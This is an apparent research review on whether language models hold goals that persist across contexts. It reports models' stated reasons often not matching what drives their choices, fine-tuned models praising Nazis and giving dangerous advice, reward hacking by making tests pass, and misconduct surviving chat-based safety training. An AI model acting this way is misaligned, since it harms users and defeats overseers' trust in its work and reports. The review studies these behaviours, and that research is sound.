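If a model's preference for saving giant pandas guides its actions, it should write a better essay when a good essay would save some. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They first had each model choose between outcomes of four kinds: lives saved in different countries, lives saved among followers of different religions, animals saved, and political policies. Utilities fitted to these choices predicted 94.4% of the choices that the researchers had held back, so the rankings were consistent by this standard.

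Each model then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translated passages from Chinese. According to the prompt, the job was a competition, and a sponsor would fund a named outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three AI judges compared the two entries without seeing the outcomes named in the prompts.

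Zhou and Ackerman also tested whether anything else in the prompt affected quality. They urged the model to do well, called it "world-class" instead of "skilled", or linked its success to a harmful cause.

| Comparison | Wins for the first version | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against less preferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Urging against no urging | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
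| "World-class" against "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful cause against no cause | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The preferred outcomes made no detectable difference for any model on any task. Urging improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, so the models could do better and the judges could tell when they did. Length may explain some of that improvement, since urging made the failure reports about 66 words longer and the judges tended to favour longer reports.

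Zhou and Ackerman also checked other explanations. A larger difference in utility between the two outcomes didn't raise the win rate, and even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives led to no better work than a competition with no stated prize. Letting the models reason before writing essays didn't help either.

The models may have doubted that the sponsor existed, but they weren't simply ignoring the promises, because harmful causes made their work worse even after the researchers excluded outright refusals. Developers probably train models to avoid the harmful causes the researchers picked. That aversion affected grant summaries and translations, although the measured preferences did not. This is mildly encouraging for Carlsmith's approach, which relies on prohibitions that hold in many situations, but a model that quietly does worse work instead of refusing is not what he has in mind.

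These models did not do better work for outcomes they ranked highly, so in this setting their rankings are poor evidence of any goal in the behaviorist sense, including one that holds across contexts. The models could still have a goal that was not among the outcomes offered. For example, a model whose only goal was to satisfy whoever gave it the job would work equally hard whatever the sponsor paid for. Zhou and Ackerman also did not test the most advanced models, and their interval does not rule out a small effect.

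### Advice, refusals and accuracy

Preferences carry over better to tasks that resemble the question used to measure them. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026), Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute measured five frontier models' preferences among 72 possible donation recipients. In separate conversations, they asked the models where a user should donate. The models' recommendations closely matched their measured preferences, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. The models also refused more often when the choice involved recipients they liked less, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.83.

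The link weakened when the models had another task to do. Slama and colleagues asked them yes-or-no questions about a passage and said that correct answers would help a user win money for a named recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate when they preferred the recipient, one tended to be less accurate, and two showed no clear link. Even in the model with the strongest link, accuracy rose only from 88.9% for its least preferred recipients to 89.5% for its most preferred. The researchers found no effect on longer tasks that required tools, but they tested only ten recipients on those tasks and could easily have missed a small effect.

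The donation results show that preferences can persist across conversations and affect what models tell users. However, "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I give to?" are nearly the same question. Slama and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may suppress their preferences when they work for a user, and that the preferences may be associations from training data, too weak to affect how well a model works.

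*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) finds a similar gap in strategic games. Preferences estimated from the models' answers to direct questions gave more weight to a partner's payoff and to the environment than preferences estimated from their play.

*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* argues that some earlier tests may have missed links between what models report and what they do. Those tests asked about broad personality traits, which only weakly predict particular actions even in people, and measured reports and behaviour in separate conversations. Asking about a specific intention in the same conversation as the behaviour might well predict it better. But a link that appears only within a single conversation would be poor evidence that a model has a goal that persists across conversations.

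### Reasons that models give for their choices

Looking for a lasting goal would be easier if models could reliably explain their own choices. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, tested this ability in four model families. They asked each model to choose between two drugs, policies or pieces of software and name the attribute that mattered most. Every option had four attributes, such as a drug's safety and efficacy, each rated low, medium or high.

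The researchers estimated the weight of each attribute in a model's earlier choices. Suppose the weights are 1.2 for safety and 2.0 for efficacy. If drug A is two levels better on safety and drug B is one level better on efficacy, safety adds 2.4 to A's score and efficacy adds 2.0 to B's. The difference of 0.4 corresponds to about a 60% chance of choosing A, mainly because of safety.

This method predicted 80.4% of new choices, but the attribute the model named as its main reason matched the method's estimate only 61.0% of the time. The two matched much more often when one attribute clearly mattered most, so some mismatches came from close calls. To test which was more accurate, Freedman and Toni took 314 mismatches and removed one attribute at a time. Removing the attribute estimated to matter most changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, compared with 36.0% for the attribute the model had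 named.

So if the travel assistant says it wants extra computing time to help its next user, that alone is weak evidence that it has such a goal. How it acts when the extra time wouldn't help that user is better evidence.

### Misconduct that spreads from narrow training

Researchers can also train a model to behave badly in one task and see how far the bad behaviour spreads. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models, or trained them further, on a small set of coding examples. The answers in these examples contained security flaws that the user hadn't asked for and the assistant didn't mention. *Conditional misalignment* (2026), by Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, reports that the models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. About 20% of answers from OpenAI's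 GPT-4o were misaligned on ordinary prompts, and 65% on prompts that resembled coding tasks.

When the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching, the same answers did not produce broad misalignment in the original tests, so the code itself doesn't explain the spread. Betley and colleagues suggested that an assistant seems to have bad intentions when it plants flaws without being asked, but not when it gives a teacher examples.

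*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting misalignment as broad but uneven across questions. Dubiński and colleagues found that misalignment can also be hidden after common remedies, such as mixing the bad examples with good ones. They tested this by asking questions with and without reminders of the bad examples.

| Training | Model | Misaligned answers, ordinary prompts | Misaligned answers, prompts with a reminder |
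|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful conversations | GPT-4o | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% helpful conversations | GPT-4o | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 helpful conversations | GPT-4o | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code requested for legitimate purposes | GPT-4.1 | Near 0% | 7.1% |

In the first three rows, the reminder was an instruction to format the answer as Python code. Cutting the share of insecure code from 90% to 20% barely reduced the misalignment that this instruction brought out. Adding 10,000 good examples after the bad ones reduced it much more.

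In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes in which only the fish dishes were poisonous. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, the model gave no misaligned answers to a user who said they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the trip was a fishing trip.

These results count against the view that what a model learns in one task stays in that task. When the reminder was present, the misconduct covered subjects far from code or cooking. But the misconduct still depended on the reminder. An assistant trained this way might plan an ordinary trip honestly but give harmful advice when the traveller asks for the itinerary as Python code.

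It is also unclear whether these models were pursuing a goal. Praising Nazis and giving bad medical advice don't obviously serve a common outcome, and the tests scored single answers, so they couldn't show whether a model would persist when it met obstacles. Emergent misalignment is better evidence for a general tendency to behave badly than for one final goal.

### Reward hacking and safety training

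In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a similar spread from training much closer to what developers use for their products. They studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by making a program's tests pass without fixing the program. According to Dubiński and colleagues, models that learned to hack rewards later behaved badly in other kinds of tasks.

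Anthropic then gave the models safety training based on human feedback, using prompts that resembled ordinary chats. Afterwards, the models no longer misbehaved on chat-like tests, but on some tests that required them to act, they still misbehaved up to 70% as often as before.

The simplest explanation is that the models learned to behave well in the kinds of situations covered by safety training. Shard theory would predict this, because training good behaviour in chats would mainly strengthen tendencies that are active in chats. But a model with a goal that holds across contexts might also behave well wherever misconduct would be corrected, and pursue its goal elsewhere. Misconduct rates alone don't distinguish these explanations. Researchers would also need to know whether the remaining cases of misconduct serve the same outcome, and whether misconduct depends on how likely it is to be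 corrected or only on how closely the situation resembles a chat.

Anthropic had more success with inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that the bad behaviour is acceptable. This reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%, even though it permits reward hacking. The result counts against the view that rewarded hacking, by itself, produces a general desire for reward that then causes misconduct elsewhere. What the model learns seems to depend heavily on whether its instructions make the hack look like cheating. The evidence is only indirect, because a model could have a general desire for reward without giving misaligned answers.

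Inoculated models can also give misaligned answers when the instruction used in training is repeated. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on false answers to trivia questions, with an instruction to give false answers. When they later repeated that instruction and asked about other subjects, 11.6% of answers were misaligned if the model had learned from its own false answers, and 21.6% if it had learned from another model's. When they asked without the instruction, inoculation prevented the broad misalignment. They used small-scale fine-tuning rather than the reinforcement learning in Anthropic's study, so these rates may not apply to Anthropic's models.

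### A direct test of a cross-context goal

Zhou and Ackerman come closest to a direct test, because they asked whether a model would work harder for an outcome outside its task. A stronger test would measure whether the model would give up some success in one task to bring about an outcome in another.

Suppose researchers suspect that the travel and software assistant wants its users' approval on every job. On Monday, it books a trip. It can use all its computing time to look for a cheaper fare, or save some for a new session that will repair a program on Tuesday. The researchers explain how saving works, but nobody asks it to save time or consider Tuesday's user. Saving makes Monday's booking slightly worse and Tuesday's repair much better.

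They then change one fact at a time. In some runs Tuesday's job needs no extra computing time, and in others the saved time expires overnight.

| What guides the assistant | Saved time helps on Tuesday | Saved time is not needed | Saved time expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| A per-task goal | Uses it all | Uses it all | Uses it all |
| A habit of saving | Saves some | Saves some | Saves some |
| A goal that covers both jobs | Saves some | Uses it all | Uses it all |

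The researchers would need to repeat the test with the jobs reversed and with other pairs of jobs, such as writing an essay and playing a game. An assistant that saved time only while booking trips would have a lasting goal, but one limited to that context. They could also vary how much the assistant had to give up to save time. If it had one goal with fixed weights, it should accept similar losses for the same gain in every job.

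Two checks would make a negative result more informative. In some runs, the researchers should tell the assistant to please both users as much as possible, to make sure it can see the advantage of saving time. They should also train another model to value approval across jobs and confirm that the test detects that goal. If the assistant saved time in 5% of runs when this was useless and 10% when it was useful, about 430 runs of each kind would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

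The test can detect only goals that researchers think to test for. A model might ignore its users' approval but still make sacrifices for another goal, so researchers would have to repeat the test with other candidates. High scores would be a sensible next candidate, because Christiano's argument implies that models trained by reward on many kinds of task will aim for them.
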